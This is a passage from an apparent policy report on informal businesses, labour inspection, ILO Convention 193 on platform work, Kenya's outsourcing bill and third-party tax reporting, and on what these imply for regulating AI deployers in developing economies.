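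*Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea, 2018) treats these three accounts as descriptions of different businesses in the same economy. It models firms of varying productivity that choose whether to register and whether to hire workers off the books, and estimates what share of Brazil's informal firms fits each account. De Soto's fits 9.3 per cent, the parasite view 41.9 per cent and the survival view 48.8 per cent.

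Applied to 1,000 informal businesses, the estimates give these results:

| Why the business is informal | Businesses | If registration is free | If the state enforces registration strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry costs keep it out | 93 | Registers | Registers if it can meet the entry costs |
| It earns more by staying out | 419 | Stays informal | Registers |
| It could not survive as a formal business | 488 | Stays informal | Closes |

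A fee waiver could get at most 93 of the 1,000 businesses to register. Strict enforcement could get 419 to register but close 488. Adding a fee waiver to enforcement could raise registrations to 512, but the 488 would still be at risk. Inspectors cannot tell which kind of business they are looking at. Ulyssea and colleagues warn that enforcement could therefore take away the livelihoods of many of the least productive entrepreneurs and their workers, although some might eventually find jobs in formal firms.

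These numbers are upper limits, and the experiments mostly fall short of them. A limit of 9.3 per cent means that up to nine or ten of the 104 Sri Lankan businesses offered the refund would register, and one did. Part of the gap may come from obstacles that a refund does not remove, such as needing the landowner's consent. Those obstacles are entry costs too, so de Soto may have been right about more businesses than the fee experiments suggest. In Belo Horizonte, an inspector's visit led 21 to 27 per cent of businesses to register, well below the limit of 42 per cent, presumably because owners doubted that the inspector would return. Real enforcement would probably shut far fewer than 488 businesses, since some of those that closed later reopened.

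The shares would also differ in a poorer country. The average informal business in Benin's survey made US$77 a month, compared with US$352 for a formal one, which suggests the survival group there may be larger than in Brazil. Without a comparable estimate for an African economy, the Brazilian shares are only a starting point for Kenya.

### Unregistered businesses in China's richest cities

*The Informal Sector in China* (Cheng, Quan and Zhang, 2026) uses about 250,000 responses to a survey of small business operators between 2020 and early 2026. Roughly half the operators had no registration, and that share has risen slightly since about 2023, although economists usually expect informality to shrink as a country grows richer. The unregistered share was higher in Beijing and Shanghai than in many poorer places, and higher in cities where people made more use of digital finance.

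China has made registration much easier. In 2014 it stopped requiring founders to pay in capital before registering a company, and new registrations of all kinds rose sharply. The number of self-employed people registering each year rose from about 8.5 million in 2013 to more than 22 million in 2023. Yet half of the operators surveyed had not registered, and a clear majority of these said they saw no use in it.

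Cheng and colleagues think digital platforms now provide what a licence used to. A lender can judge a seller from payment records, customers can check the seller's ratings, and an online shop needs no business address. Access to platforms closes about a third of the financing gap between registered and unregistered operators.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation between cities, and richer cities differ from poorer ones in many ways. The pattern also holds among service businesses alone, which suggests that the mix of industries is not the cause. The survey was conducted through the payment app Alipay, so every operator in it already used digital payments. It therefore probably overstates how well unregistered businesses in general can manage without a licence.

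If the explanation is right, AI could further reduce the incentive to register. An assistant that writes adverts, answers customers and keeps accounts makes it easier to run a business alone, without the services that come with registration. Cheng and colleagues report that the share of surveyed businesses with no employees rose from about a quarter to over half in three years. They suggest that generative AI may have contributed but leave the question open.

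The Chinese government has since raised the cost of registering again. Rules that took effect in 2025 require individual businesses to have verified commercial premises, and early observations suggest that many online sellers are deregistering to avoid paying rent. Land caused a similar problem in Sri Lanka. An AI register that required proof of address would exclude the same people.

### Who would join a register of AI deployers

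If a government opened a free register for AI deployers and did no more than announce it, the closest guide to the result would be the untreated businesses in Benin. They could also register free of charge in a day, though few had heard of this, and 2% registered within two years. A register of AI deployers would, if anything, attract a smaller share, because business registration opens the way to a bank account in the firm's name, whereas the AI register would offer nothing unless the government added a benefit.

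The businesses that joined a new register would probably be the largest, those with the best-educated owners and those already partly formal. Most would already be on another register, where the regulator could find them. A list that included them but missed the market stalls could also mislead officials about how businesses use AI, by making businesses in general look more organised and better informed than they are.

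Persuading the rest one by one would be costly. At the lower end of Benin's costs, registering 100,000 businesses would take US$120 million, more than the US$76.5 million that Rwanda estimated for its whole five-year AI policy. That would cover only registration, and the regulator would still have to supervise the businesses.

A government could try to make the register useful enough that traders want to join. Malawi's results suggest keeping it separate from tax and attaching something of immediate value, such as the bank account. For AI, that might be free access to a tested bookkeeping assistant, or somebody to call when an app makes an expensive mistake. Owners would also have to believe that the tax office never saw the list, and the Sri Lankan owners' fears suggest that a legal guarantee alone would not convince them. However, China's platforms suggest that private companies may offer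 the same help with no form to fill in.

Legal protection is harder for a platform to copy. The state could promise that a registered deployer who followed simple instructions would not be prosecuted for an honest mistake. In Lima, owners who got the licence mainly wanted to avoid bribes and fines, so protection can be worth having. But in the Sri Lankan sample, fewer than 1 per cent had paid a fine or bribe in the previous year for being unregistered. Few traders would register for protection from an AI law that nobody enforced.

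Making the register compulsory would have a different effect from business inspections. The owners in Belo Horizonte could register, close or hope the inspector stayed away. When an inspector asks about an AI licence, a trader can also stop using the app, or delete it and reinstall it the next day. Achieng's stall would therefore probably survive, but she might lose a useful tool, and careful traders would be the first to give theirs up.

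A register could work better if it covered a short list of deployers that have a reason to join. A clinic that needs a health licence, or a lender that needs a financial one, would have to register its AI system to keep its licence. Kenya's proposed register of high-risk systems is closer to this model, since it would not depend on traders like Achieng signing up.

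## Does labour inspection reach informal work?

AI rules on hiring, monitoring and job loss place most of their duties on employers. An employer can tell applicants that software ranks them, or estimate how many jobs a new system would remove, and a court can make it pay if it fails to. Labour inspectors already enforce comparable duties, so their record gives some idea of how well they could enforce these rules. They have changed how some registered firms treat their workers, but they can do little for people who work for themselves, for relatives or at the far end of a chain of contractors.

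### Who counts as an employer

Courts generally find an employment relationship where one person works under another's direction in return for pay, even if the contract describes it differently. The ILO's Employment Relationship Recommendation of 2006 advises governments to look at the facts, such as who gives the instructions, sets the hours and supplies the tools, and whether the worker depends on a single source of income. A hotel that calls its cleaner a "consultant" can therefore still owe her sick pay.

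Achieng, the Nairobi stallholder, has no employer under this test because she sets her own hours and prices. If a supermarket's AI-run delivery service takes half her customers, she loses income, but nobody has dismissed her. A niece who minds the stall without pay does take instructions, but Kenya's Employment Act defines an employee as someone who works for wages or a salary. Even if a court stretched the definition to include the niece, Achieng would be her employer.

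Subcontracting causes a different problem. Suppose a clothing brand orders from a factory, which passes the sewing to a workshop, which hands it out to women who work at home. Each contract is only between one party and the next. If the brand's forecasting software cuts its orders, the women at home may know nobody in the chain except the woman who brings the cloth. She might count as their employer, but she has no money and no say over the software.

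### Too few inspectors, too many doors

In 2006 the ILO suggested one labour inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrial market economies, 15,000 in rapidly industrialising ones, 20,000 in transition economies and 40,000 in less developed countries. Brazil, which has one of the developing world's stronger inspectorates, had fewer than 2,000 inspectors in 2023 for a labour force of about 108 million. That is at best one for every 54,000 people, which falls short of even the benchmark for less developed countries. In 2024 the government held an examination to recruit 900 more, which would bring the ratio to about one in 37,000.

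Kenya would need about 450 inspectors to meet the least demanding benchmark for the 18.1 million people in its informal sector alone. If each inspector visited 200 businesses a year, together they would make 90,000 visits a year and take 82 years to visit all 7.4 million small businesses that Kenya had in 2016. The benchmarks are based on the number of workers, but an inspector's workload depends on the number of visits. One visit to a factory can cover 500 people, while visiting 500 stallholders at the same pace would take one inspector more than two years.

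### Half a million inspections in Mexico

Inspectors can achieve more inside registered firms that hide some of their workers. *Increasing the Cost of Informal Employment* (Brenda Samaniego de la Parra and León Fernández Bujanda, 2024) studies nearly half a million work-site inspections by Mexico's labour ministry. The ministry chose the sites at random, so inspected firms could be compared with similar firms that it had not inspected.

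According to Ulyssea and colleagues, inspections raised formalisation within firms by 6 percentage points. Yet a year after their first inspection, firms had 11 per cent less formal employment than comparison firms. The gap settled at 15 per cent and was still there 18 months after the inspection.

Both results can be true because the first concerns a firm's existing informal workers, while the second concerns all its formal employees. For example, a hypothetical firm might have 100 formal employees and 30 informal ones. If the 6 points are the rise in an informal worker's chance of becoming formal, an inspection formalises about two of the 30. If the firm has only 89 formal employees a year later, when an uninspected firm would still have 100, it must have dismissed 13 others or not replaced them when they left. With a gap of 15 per cent, it would have 85 formal employees.

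Formal employees became more likely to move straight to another job, so part of the 15 per cent is a loss to the firm but not to formal employment in the country. Informal workers became more likely to end up unemployed. One probable reason the firm shrank is that off-the-books labour had kept its costs down, and it could not afford to stay the same size without that labour.

Informal workers who get a contract gain a good deal. Finamor (2024), as summarised by Ulyssea and colleagues, estimates that informal employees would on average give up 18.7 per cent of their earnings to have their jobs made formal, mostly for the stability and better prospects of finding another job. On that figure, an informal worker who spends a year without any income loses about as much as five others gain from a year of formal status. Inspections could therefore raise the formal share of jobs and still leave informal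 workers worse off as a group, if enough of them lost their jobs.

### Brazil and Argentina

Studies of whole cities and provinces are more encouraging, partly because they also count workers who move between firms. Rita Almeida and Pedro Carneiro's *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Informality* (2012) compares Brazilian cities that inspectors visited more and less often. Because inspectors may go where they expect violations, the study relies on differences in how easily they could reach each city from the nearest labour office.

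Where inspections were frequent, formal employees received more of their legally required benefits and accepted lower wages in return. Employers could not cut the pay of the lowest-paid workers below the minimum wage, so those workers gained the benefits without losing pay. This made low-paid formal jobs more attractive to informal workers, including those whose own workplaces inspectors might never visit.

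Along with that gain, stricter enforcement kept Brazilian firms smaller and raised unemployment, according to an earlier paper by Almeida and Carneiro, *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Firm Size* (2009), which used a similar method. These findings fit the Mexican result.

In *Enforcement and Compliance with Labor Regulations in Argentina* (2010), Lucas Ronconi tracked the country's provinces as their numbers of inspectors rose and fell. Because a province might hire inspectors in response to employers breaking the law, Ronconi used the timing of elections, which affected hiring for political reasons. More inspectors led to better compliance. The finding is useful to a finance ministry because the ministry controls the number of inspectors.

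Economists disagree about whether a government should tolerate informal jobs to avoid unemployment. When Brazil opened to foreign trade, informal work absorbed the shock in regions with weak enforcement, where informality rose but unemployment did not, according to research by Ponczek and Ulyssea that Ulyssea and colleagues describe. But using a later model of the Brazilian economy, Dix-Carneiro and others find that stronger enforcement makes people better off overall, even though it raises unemployment. That conclusion depends on how the model represents workers moving to more productive firms, and the overall gain does little for a worker who has no other job to go to.

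Compliance with an AI rule would also be harder to check than a payroll. A labour inspector can count the people on a shop floor and compare the number with the firm's records. To check how software ranks applicants or sets shifts, the inspector would depend on documents from the employer and complaints from staff.

### The platform work treaty

Ride-hailing drivers often have no recognised employer, although an app sets their fares, offers them trips and can close their accounts. In the Foreign Policy In Focus article *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) argue that a company that controls workers should bear the responsibilities that come with that control. They call for a presumption of employment wherever a company exercises employer-like power.

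On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding global standard for platform work. Government, employer and worker delegates passed it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The US and New Zealand governments voted against it. RIPESS (2026), a social and solidarity economy network, lists 11 governments that abstained, including India and Bangladesh, two of the countries with the most informal workers.

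The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platform workers "whether they are in the formal or informal economy" and whatever their employment status. A driver who has not registered as a business therefore has the same claim to its protections as one who has. But a company counts as a digital labour platform only if it uses automated decision-making systems, so a dispatcher who assigns delivery jobs by hand in a WhatsApp group falls outside the definition.

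In 2023, the World Bank estimated that between 154 and 435 million people worked through platforms, according to *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026), though Human Rights Watch quotes only the higher figure. Even if all 435 million were informally employed, which they are not, they would make up about a fifth of the world's informal workers.

The Convention's main rules on automated decisions and pay are these:

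| Matter | What governments must ensure | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Platforms tell workers and their organisations which automated systems monitor, evaluate or make decisions about them, and how far these affect their work | Platforms keep protection for commercially sensitive information |
| Significant decisions that harm a worker's conditions or access to work | A written explanation | The worker has to ask |
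| Withheld pay, or a suspended or closed account | A review, with "appropriate human involvement" | The worker has to ask, and the text does not require a person to make the original decision |
| Reasons for closing an account | Platforms may not act on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds | National law decides what else is unlawful |
| Pay | Workers receive what is due, in full and on time | The minimum wage is guaranteed only to employees |
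| Social security | Terms no worse than those of other workers with the same status | A self-employed driver gets what other self-employed people get, which may be nothing |

A worker's legal status matters again in the last two rows. The Convention requires governments to take measures to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work and are paid, but it does not presume that they are employees. A driver in Nairobi who wants the minimum wage would still have to prove that the platform is an employer. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, a preliminary legal analysis, stresses, however, that the Convention generally includes self-employed workers and that specific provisions let governments adapt protections to different statuses. The right to an explanation may be worth more to someone who will never win an employment case than a minimum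 wage they cannot claim.

The Convention requires governments to have mechanisms for enforcing their national laws, but it sets no number of inspectors or visits. Negotiators had planned a separate Recommendation with detailed guidance but ran out of time. The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it cannot take effect before June 2027. Unions have begun to lobby for ratification. In Mauritius, a delegation met the labour minister on 7 September to press for it, according to BWI's *Workers intensify push to ratify ILO Convention 193*.

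Inspectors would find platforms easier to check than market stalls, since platforms record every job and payment, but cost is a greater worry. Morgandi and Alzate warn in a World Bank article that treating platform workers as full employees normally raises labour costs significantly and may prevent job creation, which matters most where few formal jobs exist outside the platforms. They add that minimum wages have had mixed effects on platforms and have not always raised earnings. A platform that dominates its market could absorb more of the cost without cutting work.

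The Mexican inspections pushed people out of work. Rules on automated decisions are less likely to do so, because telling a driver why the app closed her account costs much less than paying her a minimum wage. These rules can still burden a small local platform that rents its software and cannot explain what the software does.

### Kenya's outsourcing bill

Kenya is deciding a related question for people who work for technology companies through contractors. Three clauses of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, sponsored by Senate Majority Leader Aaron Cheruiyot, concern outsourced and remote work. The bill deals mostly with foreign investment, land, housing and counterfeit goods. It is separate from the act of the same name that the President signed in December 2024.

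Clause 10 of *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Mzalendo, 2024) would extend the definition of an employee to people who work under an outsourcing arrangement or in an "information technology enabled service", whether at home or in an office. Clause 11 would require the outsourcing company to provide the worker's equipment and take responsibility for "any claim raised by an employee in relation to the contract of service". The company could not use as a defence that someone else had benefited from the work. Clause 12 would extend workplace safety law to remote locations.

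National Assembly Majority Leader Kimani Ichung'wah presents the change as overdue. In allAfrica's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026), he says the existing Act assumes a letter of appointment and a physical place of work, which many young Kenyans who serve clients online do not have. On this view, the bill would extend labour law to people it now barely covers.

Workers' leaders think the bill protects the wrong party. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) quotes Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement and has driven for Uber for 11 years. He says Uber pays nothing into his health and pension funds, and he wants clause 10 to reclassify workers hired online as employees. Frida Mwangi of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers says the bill is otherwise good but leaves loopholes for outsourcing firms.

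The bill's wording gives Alutalala some support, but not enough. The bill defines outsourcing but not an "information technology enabled service", and a driver could argue that a ride-hailing app is one. But an *employer* is still a person who has entered into a contract of service, so a court could conclude that the driver has no employer.

Press accounts of clause 11 contradict each other. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* reports that it would make outsourcing firms liable for their employees' claims, whereas Kihaki (2024), in *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers*, reports that the bill seeks to prevent workers from suing tech companies. The text supports the first account. It gives no immunity to the client, such as a social media company that hires the contractor. But the client's lawyers could argue that Parliament meant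 to release the client by naming the contractor as responsible. Adding a short sentence stating that the client's own liability is unaffected would prevent that argument.

According to the news site Kenyans.co.ke, Cheruiyot said the bill gathers changes that industry had asked for to make Kenya more attractive to investors. His explanation has not calmed the critics. The bill came two months after the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Kenya, according to the same site. Workers who went to court in 2025 alleged that lobbying by technology companies and their local contractors had produced the bill (Nderi, 2025, *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*). The timing fits that allegation but does not prove it.

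In June 2026 the High Court dismissed a petition by 36 digital workers, who said the Senate had passed the bill without enough public participation. Justice Bahati Mwamuye ruled that the case was premature because a bill still before the National Assembly is not yet law. In early July the bill was at its second reading there, with debate due to resume on 28 July.

### Suing the client of a contractor

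The moderators' case is the best Kenyan test of whether liability can move up a supply chain. More than 180 people who screened Facebook content in Nairobi worked for a contractor, Sama, and had no employment contract with Meta. In 2023 a Kenyan court held that Meta was responsible for providing and controlling the virtual workspace they used, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The moderators therefore did not need a contract with Meta to claim that someone with authority over them had violated their rights.

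Neither that ruling nor the Court of Appeal's decision that Meta can be sued settled whether the moderators had suffered the abuses they alleged. But the reasoning applies especially well to AI at work, because software often gives a client closer control over a contractor's staff than any manager could have had. A client that decides what appears on a worker's screen and measures the response can hardly claim it had no part in the working conditions.

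Clause 11 might not undo this, because a claim that a company violated someone's constitutional rights is not obviously a claim about the contract of service. Claims for unpaid wages are more exposed to the clause, and for those the defendant's wealth matters. If 180 workers each win 1 million shillings against a contractor with 20 million shillings in assets, they collect about 11 per cent of what they are owed. If the client is jointly liable, they can collect all of it, and the client has a reason to choose contractors that treat people properly.

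The new Convention would not settle the matter for Kenya. It requires governments that allow subcontracting to divide responsibilities between the platform and intermediary firms, but lets them decide how. It is also uncertain whether the Convention covers office-based moderators. Human Rights Watch lists content moderation and data labelling among the online tasks covered. A website that assigns labelling tasks by algorithm clearly fits the definition, but a contractor with an office and salaried staff may not. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that similar automated control can bring different safeguards depending on whether someone works through a platform or for a conventional organisation.

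The moderators also had advantages that informal workers usually lack. They had worked for a registered company, they knew one another, and they knew whose content they were screening. Suppose a student in Kisumu labels images at home through a cousin's account, and the cousin takes a share of the earnings. The platform's records list only the cousin, and the student may not know which company is training its model on the labels. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former outsourcing workers were still seeking accountability in November 2026, so even the better-placed workers face a long wait.

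### The duty to assess AI's effect on workers

The workforce assessment required by Kenya's AI bill covers likely job losses and measures such as retraining. The Senate may well shelve the bill, but a later law could revive the requirement, and the evidence on inspection and outsourcing suggests how to draft it.

It is better to place the duty on the deployer than on the employer. A client that uses its own software to monitor a contractor's staff is a deployer, whether or not a court would call it their employer. It would therefore have to assess the software's effect on the workers even if they had not first won a case like the moderators'.

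The assessment also has to count people who are not on the payroll. Suppose a registered supermarket has 40 declared workers and 15 undeclared ones, and installs self-service tills that replace 12 of the undeclared workers. An assessment based on the payroll would show no job losses. Inspectors trained to find hidden workers, as Mexico's are, could spot the omission if they visited before the tills were installed, while the 12 were still there.

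A badly drafted duty could increase the number of undeclared workers. If an employer has to write an assessment and pay for retraining only when declared jobs are at risk, undeclared workers become cheaper to replace than declared ones. Research on Peru by Cisneros-Acevedo, summarised by Ulyssea and colleagues, found that formal firms hired more informal workers when import competition forced them to cut costs. Retraining costs could have the same effect, although for most firms they would add much less pressure than import competition does.

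Since inspectors will visit few workplaces, the law should require deployers to give the assessment to workers and their organisations, as the Convention does for information about automated systems. Staff know who works in the shop, including anyone the owner left out. Undeclared workers would take a risk by complaining, so the law would also need to allow complaints from unions and associations.

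No deployer can sensibly assess how its system affects people outside its business. A supermarket would not know that its delivery service had taken half of Achieng's customers, and she could not prove it. The state should measure such losses. Morgandi and Alzate recommend labour market observatories that track platform workers' pay and hours. Governments could extend the idea to street trade by asking about lost customers in the household surveys that already count informal workers.

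## What taxing informal traders through third parties has achieved

Tax authorities face the same problem as labour inspectors on a larger scale, because they need to know about every sale as well as every worker. Rich countries still collect most of the tax people owe with few audits, by getting information, and often the tax itself, from companies that deal with the taxpayer. Taxation is the longest-running example of regulating people through intermediaries, and economists have tested parts of this approach on hundreds of thousands of firms.

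### Reports from employers, banks and buyers

*Third-party reporting* means that someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer, a bank or a buyer, gives the state information about the taxpayer's transactions. Under *withholding*, the third party also deducts the tax and sends it to the state before the taxpayer gets the money. A nurse in Copenhagen can hardly hide her salary when the hospital has already reported it and paid the tax on it, whereas a plumber who takes cash has a much better chance of hiding income.

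*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) cites research on Danish income tax that found little evasion except on the small share of income that nobody else reports. Third-party reports raise p, the chance of a sanction in the deterrence condition, at very little cost. A computer can compare the employer's figure with the taxpayer's for millions of people, and auditors need to look only at the mismatches.

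An employer and a worker could agree to report a lower wage than the one paid, but research summarised by VoxDev shows that such collusion becomes harder to sustain as a firm's number of employees and business partners grows. A stallholder helped by one relative can keep an agreement secret more easily than a company with 500 staff, any of whom could reveal it.

When Achieng sells a neighbour a bottle of cooking oil for cash, only the two of them know about it. Neither reports the sale on a tax return, and neither would gain by doing so. Sales like this make up much of the informal economy, and no employer or bank sees them.

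### A case of cooking oil

Poorer countries get businesses to report on each other mainly through value-added tax (VAT). Each registered business charges tax on its sales, subtracts the tax it paid its suppliers, and sends the difference to the state. According to Pomeranz, 47 countries had a VAT in 1990, and over 140 had one by the time of the study.

Suppose the tax is 10 per cent, and a case of oil passes from its maker to a wholesaler, then to a registered shop, and finally to households. To keep the arithmetic simple, the maker buys nothing that carries tax. The amounts are in shillings:

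| Seller | Buyer | Price before tax | Tax charged | Tax reclaimed | Tax sent to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil maker | Wholesaler | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Wholesaler | Shop | 1,500 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Shop | Households | 2,000 | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The state gets 200 shillings in all, which is 10 per cent of the final price. If the maker reports a sale of only 600 shillings to save 40 in tax, the wholesaler still has an invoice for 1,000 and reclaims 100, so an auditor who compares their books will find the gap. The maker could ask the wholesaler to accept a smaller invoice, but the wholesaler's reclaim would then fall by as much as the maker saved.

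The invoice trail ends at the shop, because households can't reclaim the tax and so have no use for an invoice. If the shop hides half its sales and still reclaims all 150 shillings, it will appear to buy more than it sells, which looks suspicious after a few months. A more careful owner also hides half the purchases, which means keeping 100 shillings of tax on the hidden sales but giving up 75 in reclaimed tax, a gain of only 25. If the tax were collected only in shops, the government would lose the whole 100.

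If Achieng buys the case instead, she pays the wholesaler 1,650 shillings, including 150 of tax that she can't reclaim because she isn't registered. She charges her customers no tax, so the state collects 150 shillings instead of 200 on oil sold from a stall that isn't on any of its lists.

### Warnings to firms and rewards for customers

Pomeranz tested whether this paper trail deters evasion in Chile, where VAT brings in about half of tax revenue. Most firms kept their records in handwritten books, which officials could see only during an audit. In late 2008 the tax authority began sending letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen small and medium-sized firms, saying it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Pomeranz compared these firms with about 306,600 that got no letter.

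The letters raised the VAT declared by the median firm by about 12 per cent, but it fell back to the level of the other firms after some 15 months. A letter about new features on the tax authority's website had no effect, so firms were responding to the threat of an audit and not simply to official post.

Firms that sold to both households and businesses responded to the letter mainly by reporting more household sales. It made them 1.3 percentage points more likely to declare higher household sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to businesses, the rise was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. These sales leave invoices, which make evasion easier for an audit to find, so firms that had been hiding them should have corrected them first. Pomeranz concludes that the invoices had already kept firms fairly honest. The difference could also have arisen if owners thought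 the letter was about their retail sales, but Pomeranz found no sign of this when testing the wording on almost 100 of them.

A second Chilean experiment traced how an audit warning to one firm affected its trading partners. The tax authority picked 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that it suspected of evasion, and told a random half of them that an audit was coming. Because of an earthquake and administrative delays, it audited only about 27 per cent of the sample, but those audits identified 2,829 trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while the likelihood for the firms' customers did not change. A firm that expects an audit wants proper invoices for its purchases, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales.

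Pomeranz thinks it is misleading to call VAT self-enforcing, as economists often do, because these suppliers had traded under the same tax for years and changed only when an audit seemed likely. Invoices make audits more effective but can't replace them.

The state of São Paulo, in Brazil, tried to extend the paper trail to the final customer. From October 2007, shoppers could give the cashier their taxpayer number and receive a share of the tax, plus a lottery ticket for roughly every US$50 they spent. They could also check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it had not. Naritomi's *Consumers as Tax Auditors* compared retailers, whose customers could claim the rewards, with wholesalers, who sell mostly to other businesses. The programme raised retailers' reported sales by an average of 21 per cent over four years.

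The rise was larger in trades with many customers and small purchases, where a shopkeeper offering discounts in return for silence would have had to make the same deal hundreds of times. Firms reported 7 per cent more receipts after a first complaint. For at least six months, people who won as little as US$5 in the lottery asked for more receipts than people who had the same odds but won nothing.

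The rewards also cost money, and firms offset part of the rise by reporting higher expenses. Naritomi calculates that tax revenue was 9.3 per cent higher after accounting for both. A good deal of evasion probably remained. The state's finance secretary had said that retailers evaded tax on about 60 per cent of their sales. If that was right, a typical shop would have gone from reporting 40 reais in every 100 to reporting about 48 under the programme.

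Naritomi notes that the tax authority cannot see unregistered firms. A shopper who gives an ID number at a registered shop adds to an existing record, but a stall like Achieng's has no till connected to the state. The programme made already registered shops more honest, which is progress only on the intensive margin.

### Costs that nobody else reports

Third-party reports cover only what the third party saw. Ecuador's tax authority had been collecting data on firms' sales from their customers, banks and credit card companies since 2007, but had hardly used it. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than these records implied, and asked them to correct their corporate income tax returns within ten working days.

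*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that only 10 to 20 per cent of the companies sent notices by Ecuador's tax authority corrected their returns. Some notices never arrived, but most companies ignored them, and Ecuadorian law made it difficult to prosecute them. When the notice stated the revenue that the authority had found, 36 per cent of the companies that corrected their returns entered exactly that figure. When it gave no figure, companies declared only 36 cents more for each dollar of the gap between their original return and the authority's figure.

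The companies also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". The standard notice gave the example of a company that had declared US$190,500 in revenue when the records showed US$255,300. Ecuador taxed profits at 25 per cent after companies had shared 15 per cent with their employees. Correcting the revenue alone would have added about US$13,800 to that company's tax, but only about US$550 if the company had also raised its reported costs by the typical amount.

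Some of the extra costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a company worried about audits has a reason to leave out both sales and costs so that it looks smaller. But they could not explain the pattern by honest mistakes or careless bookkeeping. Companies offset large corrections in about the same proportion as small ones, and they preferred costs that are hard to check. VAT is less open to false costs, since a cost that one firm claims has to appear as another firm's sale.

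### Supply chains that split in two

Reporting also affects who trades with whom. In the cooking oil example, the registered shop makes 500 shillings on the case. Achieng would have to charge 2,150 shillings to make as much, because she can't reclaim the 150 she paid in tax. Households would pay the shop 2,200, so they would save 50 shillings by buying from Achieng. A registered restaurant would reclaim 200 of the shop's price and pay a net 2,000, which is 150 less than Achieng charges. She will tend to sell to households and other unregistered businesses, and the restaurant will look for a registered supplier.

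de Paula and Scheinkman (2009), in *Value Added Taxes, Chain Effects and Informality*, looked for this pattern among more than 48,000 very small Brazilian businesses surveyed in 2003. A business was more likely to be registered for tax if firms in the industries it bought from or sold to were registered. Ten percentage points more registration among its customers' industries went with a chance of registration about 6 points higher, and the same difference among its suppliers' industries with about 3.6 points. Registered owners may differ from others in ways that the survey missed, so these are correlations, though the link with large business customers survived several statistical checks.

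More persuasive evidence comes from goods that Brazil taxes differently. A tyre manufacturer, for example, pays the VAT for the whole chain, based on an estimate of the final price. Nobody who sells the tyre afterwards owes or reclaims VAT, so a garage does not need an invoice and has no tax reason to avoid an unregistered seller. Among small businesses dealing in goods taxed this way, including cars, fuel and cigarettes, the link between a business's registration and that of its customers disappeared.

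Brazil tends to collect tax from producers where a few of them supply many small sellers. It taxes tyres this way without having to find the roadside sellers, who need no paperwork. The tax is less accurate because it is based on an estimate of the retail price, and the state has no record of what the seller charged.

The tax authority in the Indian state of West Bengal recorded which firms traded with each other, so the split can be examined more closely there. *Taxation and Supplier Networks* (Gadenne, Nandi and Rathelot, 2023) uses data on 4.8 million annual pairs of suppliers and customers between 2010 and 2016. Firms with a turnover below 5 million rupees could opt out of VAT and pay 0.25 per cent of their sales instead, but they could not then reclaim tax on purchases. After allowing for size, place and industry, the share of sales made to other VAT payers was 14 percentage points higher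 for VAT-paying firms than for firms that had opted out.

All of these firms were on the tax register, so the study doesn't show how wholly unregistered businesses behave, though those businesses face the same disadvantage. Gadenne and colleagues estimate that a firm is 12 percentage points more likely to choose VAT if all its trading partners pay it than if none do. In their simulation of a reform that removes VAT from sales between firms, firms outside the VAT scheme grow by 5.5 to 7.5 per cent and the state loses a little revenue. A reporting system that rewards trade between the firms inside it therefore holds back the small firms outside it.

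Kenya has recently strengthened that reward. Since January 2024, under the Finance Act of 2023, a business can generally deduct an expense from its taxable income only if it has an invoice from eTIMS, the revenue authority's electronic system. A café that bought 100,000 shillings' worth of vegetables from a grower who issued no such invoice would lose the deduction and, at the company tax rate of 30 per cent, owe 30,000 shillings more in tax. The café would therefore have a clear reason to switch to a grower who issues these invoices.

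An amendment in December 2024 tried to spare small suppliers by having the buyer issue the invoice when the seller is a small business or farmer with a turnover of no more than 5 million shillings. This puts the paperwork on the party that gains from it. The grower still ends up in the revenue authority's records, though, and might well prefer a cash buyer for that reason. The Sri Lankan owners who feared the tax office had a similar concern. The rule also leaves out Achieng's sales to households, which have no business expenses to deduct.

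### Taxes on mobile money

Mobile-money companies can see payments to unregistered traders, and several African governments have taxed the transfers directly. Telecom groups or their affiliates usually run the services, so a government can collect the tax from a few companies. Uganda introduced a 1 per cent tax on mobile-money transactions in July 2018. After protests and a fall in use, it cut the rate to 0.5 per cent in November and limited the tax to withdrawals.

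Ghana's Electronic Transfer Levy, or E-levy, lasted longer. It began in May 2022 at 1.5 per cent of the amount sent, fell to 1 per cent in January 2023 and ended in April 2025. The government explicitly justified it as a way of taxing the informal economy, according to *Mobile money taxation and informal workers*, a study of how workers in Accra used mobile money and viewed the levy. The law included measures to limit the effect on poorer people, notably an exemption for the first 100 cedis a person sent each day.

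The exemption protected people who sent small sums, but the size of a transfer was a poor guide to income. Suppose a trader sends her supplier 1,000 cedis a day for stock that she resells for 1,050. After the exemption, she pays 9 cedis at the 1 per cent rate, which is 18 per cent of her profit. A clerk who earns more than she does but sends 80 cedis a day to his mother pays nothing. A tax on transfers falls on turnover, so it takes a larger share of profit from traders with thin margins.

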